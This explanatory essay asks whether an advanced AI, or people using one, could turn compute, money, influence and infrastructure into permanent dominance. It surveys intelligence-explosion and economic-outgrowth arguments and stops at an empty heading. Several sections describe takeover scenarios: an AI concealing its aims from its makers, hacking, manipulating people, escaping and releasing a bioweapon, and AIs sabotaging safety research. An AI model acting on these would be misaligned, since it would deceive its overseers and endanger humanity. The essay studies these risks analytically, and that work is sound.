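# Could an Advanced AI Turn Resources and Infrastructure into Lasting Dominance?

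## What lasting dominance by an AI would mean

Lasting dominance by an AI is a hypothetical outcome where an advanced AI system, or people relying on such systems, gathers so much computing power, money, influence and control over infrastructure that nobody else can ever again compete. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned of AI in the hands of autocratic governments and also named AI companies as a danger, as Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

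Most leads do limited harm, because others can correct them. *What is a Singleton?* (2005), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the example of a state with a ruinous economic system. It may fall behind its competitors, other states may invade it, some of its people may leave, foreign inventions may reach it, and a better-run country may inspire reform or revolution. All of these correctives depend on the existence of other independent societies. If one actor permanently defeated everyone else, no such societies would remain, and its mistakes would last unless it chose to correct them.

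### Acquiring, prevailing and lasting

The word "dominance" conflates three questions: whether an actor can acquire the resources, whether it can use them to prevail over others, and whether its position would last. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

Suppose a company builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the work that people can do, and becomes enormously rich. Its government still has an army, can watch what the company is doing and, as Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) points out, can take control of it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made much the same point in the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He thought an economically dominant firm was far more likely to have its assets seized by force than to start taking the world's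 resources without serious repercussions, unless its AI's abilities jumped rapidly and unexpectedly.

An actor can also gain dominance and then lose it. Nazi Germany overran much of Europe, but its "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their native allies conquered it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman discuss both cases in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) and point out that a worldwide regime would have no outsiders to end it, as these two did.

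Evidence that AI is concentrating wealth or authority is not enough to predict permanent disempowerment. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), anyone who makes that prediction must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

### Who might hold the position

In the simplest case, the holder is one AI system, and the "other agents" are all people, firms, governments and other AIs. Because software is easy to copy, that one system might be running in thousands of places. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Such a regime would have no disloyal officers, and the "other agents" would be everyone who is not a copy.

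Treating the copies as one holder assumes that they stay loyal to a common goal, but they may not fully trust one another to do so. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that a system has reason to replicate itself, since losing any one copy then matters less. Yet each copy would usually still try to preserve itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

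Many AIs with different owners and goals could also collectively hold a dominant position over humans in general, even if no single AI dominated the others. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, observes that automation shifts power even when there are many competing actors, because people whose work nobody needs lose their leverage.

Humans could also hold this kind of dominance. For a company, the other agents are its rivals, its own government, foreign governments and the public. For a state, they are other states and, if the rulers no longer need their people's cooperation, its own citizens. A small group using AI to seize power would shut out nearly everyone, including most of its own colleagues and compatriots. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes the result as the political disempowerment of almost all humans. The researcher Tom Davidson,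 whom the LessWrong essay quotes, notes that the story changes little whether a superhuman AI seizes power for itself or for the few people who control it.

Forethought considers a private company the least likely of these holders to end up ruling, for the reason already given. A single government doesn't face that constraint, but other countries could threaten war, or withhold components for making chips, until it shared its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI). A coalition of governments would be harder to threaten because it could include the whole chip supply chain and would have fewer potential enemies outside it.

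### Decisive strategic advantage, singleton and lock-in

Bostrom's name for the ability to win outright is a decisive strategic advantage: a lead, in technology and whatever else counts, large enough to allow complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the notion is relative to the situation. A technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might be insufficient today. (RAND, a policy research organisation, has a cousin of the term, "decisive economic advantage", for a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower cannot restore the balance in time.)

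It can be hard to tell whether anyone has such an advantage. The reading group debated whether the United States had one in 1945, when it alone had the atomic bomb. One commenter thought it could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly replenishing its stock of bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory and army, and most of its manufacturing capacity, to the Germans, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. KatjaGrace added that even if the country could have done it, a small group within the country would have struggled to. The disagreement shows that whether an advantage is decisive depends on how much damage the other side can absorb as well as how much the leader can inflict.

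Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. Being ahead of rivals is not enough to meet this definition. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful friendly machine, or even a moral code that agents everywhere found it in their interest to follow and enforce. A singleton therefore need not be an AI. It need not be bad either, since it could end arms races, for example, and still allow plenty of variety and disagreement. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form one.

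An actor with a decisive strategic advantage might never become a singleton, for example if it published its models and gave up its lead. A singleton could also form by agreement, without any actor defeating the others.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define an important feature of the long-run future as locked in at a certain moment if it was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes left that have any real probability. They are especially concerned with values. Many different values might have come to guide the powerful before the lock-in, but only a much smaller set realistically can afterwards. MacAskill calls their definition the best he knows of, while granting that nothing fixes how much uncertainty is "notable". The obvious alternative, defining lock-in as a state of affairs that nobody can change, would exclude cases where rulers could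 change course at any time but never will.

This definition of lock-in covers some odd cases, including human extinction and a future in which separate groups settle space in different directions and can never again coordinate, though none dominates another. A hegemon's victory over its rival could also be a lock-in if it continued to shape everything afterward, even if the hegemon changed its form of government many times. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also argue that AGI would make lock-in feasible for millions of years, but their argument assumes an institution that already has uncontested dominance, so it doesn't show whether anyone could achieve it.

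### Why an AI would gather resources at all

States and companies have familiar motives for seeking dominance, but the claim that an AI would seek it needs an argument, since nobody is likely to build an AI with world domination as its stated purpose.

Omohundro made the classic argument using a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. More of either would help it win more games, so a rational robot adopts the subgoals of acquiring both. Nothing in its goal counts against theft, so it would consider breaking into computers and robbing banks. It also benefits from acquiring resources early, because it can use them for longer and keep them from others. The same reasoning applies to nearly any goal. In 2012, Bostrom generalised it as the instrumental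 convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means, including resources, because these improve the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals.

The usefulness of power does not by itself show that an AI would seek lasting dominance. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), by the philosopher David Thorstad, distinguishes three claims, each stronger than the last. The first is that power would help agents achieve many goals. The second is that agents will actually pursue it, which does not follow from the first because agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The third claim, which the fear of takeover requires, is that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently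 disempowering humanity. An agent could want some power without going that far, just as very few of the people who want a salary want to control the world.

Thorstad accepts that training can leave an AI with somewhat wrong goals, but sees no good argument that the error will be large enough. He told GPT-4o, an older language model, to suppose that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible reasons. This is weak evidence about what an agent would do if it could gain real power. But the example isn't needed to support the logical point that a reason to want more of something is not a reason to want all of it regardless of the consequences.

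Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), tries to say exactly how much of the argument holds. His agent maximises expected utility, and an observer knows nothing about what it values. Being in a position t leaves certain lotteries open to the agent, a lottery being a set of probabilities over final outcomes. Call the set of them L(t). The position is worth as much to the agent as the best lottery in it:

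u(t) = max u(l), over all l in L(t)

If one position gives an agent every option that another does, plus more, the best outcome it can reach from there is at least as good, whatever the agent values. In that sense, power is useful for almost any goal.

But many positions don't nest in this way. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Position A lets the agent rule one out and then draws evenly from the other nine, while position B lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that values one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1 gets 1 from A and 11/12 from B. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 gets 1/9 from A and 1/4 from B. An observer who doesn't know the agent's goals therefore can't tell which position it will prefer. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can avoid this problem. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri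 Gallow also uses decision theory and finds biases towards leaving less to chance and towards preserving one's own desires. As Tarsney reads him, though, Gallow does not count power-seeking among the genuinely convergent goals.

The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be worth more to an agent of this kind, and coming close to it is worth nearly as much. An agent with a good chance of gaining such power might therefore accept large sacrifices and risks. The theory predicts little about a world with many agents, where even the strongest cannot hope to come near absolute power and trying is dangerous. The motive to dominate therefore depends partly on whether dominance is achievable, which the abstract argument cannot settle.

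Seeking power also does not always mean taking it from others. Tarsney gives the example of a group ordering pizza in which everyone is so deferential that any member could get whatever topping they asked for, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Parties compete for power when they want different things and will not give way.

### What there is to gather

The resources that matter most here are compute (the processing power, chips and data centres used to train and run AI), money, influence over people and institutions, and control of infrastructure that others depend on, such as electricity and communication networks.

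Money, compute, influence and infrastructure can each be turned into the others. Money can buy chips, lobbying, advertising, power stations and network operators. Compute earns money when its owner rents it out or runs AI workers on it, and those workers can also help build and run infrastructure. The owner can also use compute to persuade people on a large scale. *Extreme power concentration* cites a UK government study that found AI models more persuasive in ordinary chats than expert canvassers. Influence attracts investors and public contracts, and it can secure a supply of scarce chips or a permit for a power line. Whoever controls infrastructure can charge for its use, house and power their own chips with it, and pressure anyone who could not manage without it.

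Converting one resource into another is often hard. The LessWrong essay uses the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds, and notes that these can be converted into one another but are usually surprisingly independent. A powerful FBI official, for example, may find it hard to become very rich or famous. Most conversions require someone else to sell, lend, vote or sign, and they can refuse. Running AI at scale still depends on a small number of chip designers, chip makers and cloud companies, even when the model itself is free to download. Military power is on Mann's list but is not one of the four resources, and it may well decide whether an actor rich in all four keeps them.

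### Where opinion divides

There are four competing views of how far this could go. Some people think an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI and progress accelerates, would put the first project so far ahead that it would secure dominance before rivals could react. Others think a steady accumulation of advantages would be enough, as Daniel Kokotajlo argued in his 2019 post *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. A third group expects no single winner and worries instead that AI systems will come to dominate collectively as people hand over more of their work and decisions. A fourth expects leads to fade because rivals buy, copy, steal or rediscover whatever put the leader in front.

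## The case that a fast jump in ability would decide the matter

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every such task could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, a process Good called an intelligence explosion. People who expect a single AI project to become dominant usually start from his argument and add three claims: the explosion would turn a lead of a few months into a large gap in ability, the gap would bring the leader money, compute and new technology, and the leader would act before its rivals caught up.

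### Research that speeds itself up

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended this view in 2008 in a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. He argued that scientists had always used better tools to do better science, but the brains using those tools had stayed the same. He thought an AI that improved its own design would remove that constraint.

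Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When each fission caused slightly fewer than one further fission on average, the reaction died away. Once the average rose slightly above one, the reaction grew until the team shut it down. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to similarly either die away or run away. Steady progress would require research to get harder at exactly the rate the researchers got better, which would be a strange coincidence.

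He also took evolution as evidence that modest changes to a mind can have huge effects. A human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, but humans have far more than three or four times as much technology. Hanson expected useful discoveries to be too numerous, and to spread too easily, for one project to monopolize them.

The reactor comparison explains why there might be a threshold, but AI research could still be below it, depending on how quickly discoveries get harder to find.

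### The threshold

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson quantify this argument in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They suppose that AI does every task in AI research and that the stock of chips stays fixed, so further progress has to come from software, such as better algorithms, training methods and data. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further, but the easy discoveries run out along the way.

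In a toy example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress keeps slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half each time, each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. Physical limits would stop the process before then, but nobody knows how much better software could get first.

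The quantity that separates the two cases is r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If S is the level of software and C is all the research effort so far, then

S ∝ C^r

When AIs do the research on fixed chips, the effort they add each month is proportional to S. Software's growth rate is then proportional to S/C. Since C is proportional to S^(1/r), the growth rate is proportional to S^(1 − 1/r), and each doubling of software multiplies it by

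2^(1 − 1/r)

At r = 1 this factor is exactly 1, and growth is exponential. At r = 1.2 it is about 1.12, so every doubling speeds growth up by 12%. At r = 0.8 it is about 0.84, so every doubling slows growth by 16%.

Small differences in r compound. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month, as in Eth and Davidson's illustration, software becomes a thousand times better in a little over six months with r = 1.2 and in about two years with r = 0.8. Even two years is fast, because they put the doubling time in 2025 at roughly six months, and at that rate a thousandfold improvement takes five years.

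The threshold matters even more in a race. Suppose a second project reaches full automation three months after the first, with equally good chips and no copying. If r is 1.2, the leader's software is about 11 times better than the follower's at that moment, and about 70 times better by the time the leader completes its thousandfold improvement. If r is 0.8, the leader's advantage shrinks from about six times to about one and a half times by the time it completes the same improvement. So a head start of a few months becomes an ever larger gap in ability above the threshold, while below it the follower narrows the gap even without copying.

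### Whether research is above the threshold

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research behind it has grown. Epoch AI, a research group, did this for image recognition and got a central estimate of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

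Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, added language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. This gave a higher central estimate of r than for image recognition, with the whole 90% range above 1. But paper counts are a poor measure, partly because they leave out ideas borrowed from other fields and most of the work of training a model, which is never published. Ho and Whitfill therefore made another estimate using OpenAI's own inputs. Its compute spending had grown at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85, while software efficiency in the field had grown at about 1.1. If compute counts for two thirds of research input and staff for one third, r is just under 1.

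All these figures come from a period when researchers had more chips every year. If software improved itself on a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers would still have to test their ideas, and a million of them would have to share the same computers. Ho and Whitfill illustrate the possible effect by giving compute a weight of two thirds in research input. With compute held constant, only the remaining third can grow, so r falls to a third of its measured value. An estimate would have to start above 3 to stay above the threshold, and none of their central estimates does.

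Their formula still lets extra researchers make up for missing compute, at a declining rate. If compute and researchers are harder to substitute for each other, there is a hard ceiling. Economists often write this as

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where K is compute, L is labour and a negative ρ means that each is of limited use without the other. With ρ = −0.2, an unlimited number of researchers raises output by a factor of 2^5, or 32. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, gives about 30 for the same case, even if the researchers are godlike. That would still cut a six-month doubling time to about six days at first. But once research effort has hit the ceiling it can no longer grow to offset the rising difficulty, and progress slows.

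Eth and Davidson have several replies. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn a lot from small experiments: OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. And AI researchers with time to spare could catch bugs before a run, pick experiments more carefully and stop each one as soon as the result was clear. Even so, Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for r to between 0.5 and 2 to account for the fixed supply of chips, a range that allows either outcome.

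Newer evidence has not settled whether limited compute would prevent an intelligence explosion. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on AI companies to estimate how well labour can replace compute in research. In its baseline model, labour replaces compute easily, which favours an explosion. A second version, which accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, suggests the opposite. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) argues that some earlier analyses underestimated the speed of software progress, which makes an explosion more likely. But it adds that much of the gain may come from a handful of innovations that help mainly in very large training runs, and such progress needs more compute. Ho and Whitfill would like to see direct tests, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring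 how much each group discovers.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, describe two further feedback loops, in which AI designs better chips and helps to produce more of them. Both could keep an explosion going after progress from software alone had stalled. But they would be slower because they require building factories, which would give rivals more time.

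### How the leader would take over

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the fullest account of the later steps. He treats the speed of improvement as the effort applied to an AI's design divided by the difficulty of improving it. Once the AI itself supplies most of the effort, each improvement increases the effort available for the next. If an AI goes from human level to far beyond it in minutes, hours or days, Bostrom thinks two projects are unlikely to be making that transition at the same time, since even close competitors in technology tend to be months apart. The first to finish would probably have a decisive strategic advantage. If the transition takes decades, several projects could go through it side by side. If it takes months or years, he thinks either outcome is possible.

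His takeover story begins with people doing most of the work on an AI. At some point the AI becomes better at designing AI than they are, and its abilities rise rapidly in every area, including strategy, persuasion, hacking and inventing new technology. It then prepares in secret, hiding its real aims and cooperating with its makers while it earns money, breaks into computers and talks people into doing things for it. When it no longer needs secrecy, it strikes, perhaps with weapons nobody else has thought of.

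An AI might also be more willing to strike than the United States was in 1945. Bostrom points out that human leaders have colleagues who might refuse, and that they often prefer a safe position to a gamble for a bigger one. An AI with one settled goal and no factions would have fewer such reasons to hold back, though it would still have some if it was unsure of winning.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the bleakest version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say engineers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI until it behaves well in training, but do not write its motives into it. The drives that produce the good behaviour may therefore be quite different from the ones its makers wanted. In their view, a superintelligence with such drives would have uses for the world's matter and energy that did not include keeping people alive. In the book's story, an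 AI called Sable escapes from its company, gets money and computers, recruits human helpers and releases an engineered virus. People then depend on AI to treat the disease, which gives Sable still more control over the world.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how an AI would take over. They compare it to playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, where you can predict that you will lose but not which moves will beat you. The comparison assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. A strong player can beat a better one who starts without a queen and both rooks, and an AI that had just escaped would own almost nothing. They answer that the real world, unlike chess, has rules that people have not discovered yet, especially in biology, so a smarter player may have moves its opponent doesn't know exist. That is plausible, but it leaves open how much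 smarter the AI would have to be.

### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo published in 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, works through the argument in detail. Lifland retold it in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety. By early 2026 in the scenario, AI has made software progress one and a half times as fast at "OpenBrain", the leading American company. A year later, OpenBrain's AIs have almost automated coding, and China, until then well behind, steals the model. OpenBrain gets from automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, within about a year. Signs emerge that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and people from the company has to decide whether to slow down, with China only a few months behind.

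In the ending the team thought more likely, the race continues. The AIs make sure their successors share their goals, and the company and the government give them more and more work because they do it so well. In 2028 and 2029, the AIs direct people to build robots, which build factories that make more robots. In 2030, the AIs kill nearly everyone with a bioweapon. Lifland puts the point of no return in late 2027. After that, people might still formally approve decisions but would have little real power.

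The American AI never defeats the Chinese one, though. The two governments agree that a new AI will serve the goals of both countries' systems, without realising that neither system is loyal to its makers. So even here, the jump in ability decides the contest between AIs and people but not the one between the leading AI and its nearest rival, which ends in a bargain.

The forecasts behind the scenario have changed since it came out. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 at the time and later slipped to about 2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A few months later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed. At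 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. These later forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down.

The change most relevant to dominance is in the forecast of what happens after that. The forecasters had left out the time it takes to retrain a model each time someone finds a better method, and when they added it, very fast takeoffs became less likely. Eth and Davidson had also considered this delay, and argued that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could make training three times faster and still leave a factor of ten for a larger model. Retraining would then delay an explosion rather than prevent it, but a delay of months could be enough for a close rival to catch up. On AXRP, Lifland gave a median of two years from automated coder to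 superintelligence, with a one-in-five chance that it takes about ten years or more.

### Software without factories

To rule, a superintelligent program would still need electricity, chips and some way of dealing with armies, and none of these doubles every few weeks.

One reply is that an AI could use what other people already have. Bostrom's AI hires or deceives them. In *AI 2027* the AI hardly needs to, because each government fears that a country which keeps AI out of its industry and army will lose to one that doesn't. Another reply is that a weapon can be small, as Sable's virus is. Conquest also doesn't have to wait for an economic boom. European powers directly ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans by 1700, but world economic growth didn't really pick up until around 1850.

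These replies are more convincing if the opponent is humanity as a whole than if it is a rival with its own AI. Lifland's AIs wait more than two years after the point of no return, because they want to be sure that they can survive without people. They can wait because no human can stop them. A company or state six months ahead of its nearest competitor could not safely wait that long, because the competitor could have its own superintelligence long before the leader's robots had finished building. If software was by then approaching its physical limits, the two systems might be about equally good. The leader would have to use its six months to cripple the competitor's project, perhaps by hacking its data centres or by getting its own government to use force. Such an attack could start a war with a nuclear power, and better software is little protection against existing missiles.

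## The case that steady accumulation would be enough

A company six months ahead of its rivals today has a somewhat better product. If technology were advancing a hundred times as fast, a six-month lead would equal fifty years of progress at today's pace. Some people therefore think an actor could become dominant without a sudden jump in ability, as long as it started slightly ahead and kept what it gained.

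### A few months' lead in a faster world

Critics of the fast-jump view often cite Paul Christiano, who expected something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. They picture progress spread over many competing projects. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's forecast for the sake of argument, but still gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to.

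Kokotajlo drew his evidence from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. A squadron could have kept shooting down planes built 30 years earlier until it ran out of ammunition. He thought the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten the entire world of 1910, though this is generous, since nobody in 1910 could have supplied it with spare parts. If a 30-year lead was enough in the industrial era, a lead of between four months and three years should be enough when progress is 10 to 100 times faster. Leads of that length are common in technology. But a six-month lead is worth 30 years only if progress is at least 60 times faster, well into the upper half of Christiano's range.

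Kokotajlo also argued that the lead would last. In his model, every project can use all published ideas plus the ones it has kept secret, so the leader needs only the largest secret stock, even if the rest of the world combined discovers more. He expected research to speed up enormously while leaks and spying continued at roughly their current pace, because humans would still be doing them. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. The leader also wouldn't have to sell its inventions quickly to survive, since investors and parent companies already tolerate years of losses from AI developers.

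Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), explaining that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rivals gain 100 new ideas a year, which puts them about a year behind. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the same 100 ideas give the leader a lead of only about five weeks. The lead in time shrinks by the same factor that progress speeds up, so the leader is no further ahead in technology than before.

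To stay a year ahead, the leader would have to build up its secret stock as fast as general progress accelerates. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As both accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. In this analogy, published research is a strong wind blowing on both cars. If most of their acceleration came from the wind, the gap in seconds would shrink dramatically.

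He still believes that a lead of a few months to three years would be enough if it lasted, and that such leads are common. He also thinks a company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably dominate. So the argument holds only for a leader whose progress comes largely from its own work and doesn't spread to competitors.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

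Tom Davidson considers an economy with this property in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He asks whether the country leading in AI could come to produce nearly all the world's output by growing, without attacking anyone.

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, and two economies that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size. A country can't use its output to manufacture more workers, which is one limit on its growth. If AI and robots could do all the work, a country could use its output to build more of them, and they would produce more output in turn. Growth would then become superexponential, meaning that its percentage rate would keep rising. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

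To illustrate the effect, he gives each country's output by the same equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the country's starting output, t is time in years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a bigger economy grows faster. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 60, everyone else together starts with 40, and k is 1/600. The leader begins by growing at 10% a year and the others at just under 7%.

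| Years | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the leader's share would have stayed at 60%. In the equation, the leader's output becomes infinite after ten years, so it can describe a real economy only until growth reaches physical limits.

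The others reach the leader's starting output of 60 after five years, and they stay exactly five years behind throughout. That five-year lead makes the leader one and a half times as large as the others at the start and about 50 times as large by year 9.9. This scenario corresponds to Kokotajlo's analogy of two cars with no wind.

Davidson also calculates how fast growth would have to become. At today's growth rate of 3% a year, an economy 50% larger than another is about 14 years ahead of it. If both go through the same acceleration until output doubles every two years, that 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large as the other. He thinks factories and AI workers might eventually double in weeks.

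### Trade and supply chains

The calculation treats each country as self-contained, but countries trade. Economies that trade extensively share the benefits of growth and act more like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading while other countries continued to trade with one another, its share would fall, by the same equation, from 25% to less than 6% within seven years. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

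Davidson thinks a leader in AI might come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share grew eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar gain relative to everyone else would take the United States to a little over 70%. A bloc could reach a majority sooner. By his figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce just over half, though they would lose that majority if even Australia, the smallest member, left.

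No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for instance, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on many other specialised suppliers around the world. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, so it could threaten to stop trading in order to win terms that let it pull ahead. It could also withdraw from trade gradually. Once its economy can double in weeks, a few weeks of slower growth would be a small sacrifice for dominance.

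This reply assumes that a break would hurt everyone equally. If the leader's output fell by two thirds and everyone else's by only half, a 60 to 40 lead would become a tie at 20 each, and the threat would lose its force.

### Whether the leader could prevent copying

Davidson is least sure of his answer to the problem of diffusion, in which followers copy technology that the leader had to discover. This is partly how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 made similar systems much easier to build, because it showed that performance rose as the model spent more computing power on a question. Customers can train their own models on a model's answers, and a foreign company can buy a robot or a phone and take it apart.

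The leader's own companies would probably do most to spread its technology abroad. AI workers are most valuable when they have factories, materials and human labor to work with, and most of these are in other countries. In Davidson's example, American AIs tell German workers how to use their existing machines to build better robots. The American company makes money, but the robots, and the next generation they build, are in Germany. Each sale makes the seller richer but also helps other countries learn the technology. This reduces the leader's future share of the world economy, a loss the seller doesn't bear. A government that wanted its economy to outgrow the rest of the world's would therefore have to forbid many profitable sales.

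American policy currently encourages technology exports. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes them as a way of establishing global dominance. Exports may make other countries dependent on American suppliers, but they also spread the leader's technology, an effect that Davidson's growth equation leaves out.

How much copying helps rivals depends on whether they have advanced AI too. If only the leader had it, human engineers elsewhere would have to reverse-engineer its products at human speed. By the time they had copied one robot, the leader might be several generations ahead. If the engineers could use AI almost as good as the leader's, copying would speed up along with invention, and working from a finished product should usually be easier than starting from nothing. Davidson's argument is therefore strongest when the leader's AI is far ahead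 and hardly anyone else can rent it.

Davidson sees two main ways a country might try to prevent copying. A small group could seize power, use obedient AIs to run the government and the economy, and block trades that helped rivals. Or the United States and its allies could restrict authoritarian countries' access to AI to outgrow them, extending the export controls that already cover AI chips. A bloc led by China could do the same to its rivals. He considers restriction by the United States and its allies the most likely route.

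Members of such a bloc might worry about setting a precedent. Suppose 100 people each control an equal share of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson replies that people sometimes take such risks, as coup plotters do, and that AI might help members make binding promises not to split again. He finds two other replies more convincing: a shared ideology such as democracy could hold the bloc together, and a single country has a government that can stop its own regions from breaking away.

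He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He does not know whether any country would make that effort, and he sets aside the possibility that others would go to war to stop the leader. Even a successful leader could lose its position once technology reached its limits and others caught up, unless it had used its lead to claim resources in space. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, RAND's Sytsma models more formally how a temporary lead could become economic dominance.

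### One company against everyone else

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, which it might get by automating AI research before anyone else. It could then protect that monopoly by buying most of the world's compute, lobbying for favourable regulation or sabotaging its rivals. AI would eventually do far more of the world's mental work than humans, so the company would control nearly all of it.

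It would still need factories, machines and vehicles. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, or four years of world output. No company could buy more than a small part of that, but it might build equipment that makes more equipment. Suppose it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. If the capital doubles every month, the company ends up with

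$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

which is more than everyone else has.

Davidson bet against this because he expected physical capital to double about once a year just after AGI arrived. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months. Even if capital doubled every three months, the company would need more than two years to pass $400 trillion, and longer if everyone else's capital was growing too.

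He later edited the essay to say that he should have considered how capable AI is just after a software intelligence explosion, when it might be much better at designing robots than the first AGI was. This made him think monthly doubling more plausible, though in the essay he still rates the company's overall chances as low. The change also makes the company case less of an alternative to the fast-jump view, because the company now needs a software explosion before its factories can grow fast enough.

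A company does have one advantage over a country. Its managers can refuse any sale that would help rivals catch up, while a government has to restrain thousands of firms. But unless the company could do without other companies' machines and expertise, it would have to deal with suppliers such as ASML, which could demand a large share of the profits or wait for a better offer from another AI company. Its government would also have strong reasons to intervene before the company had more factories than the rest of the country.

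### Unequal returns

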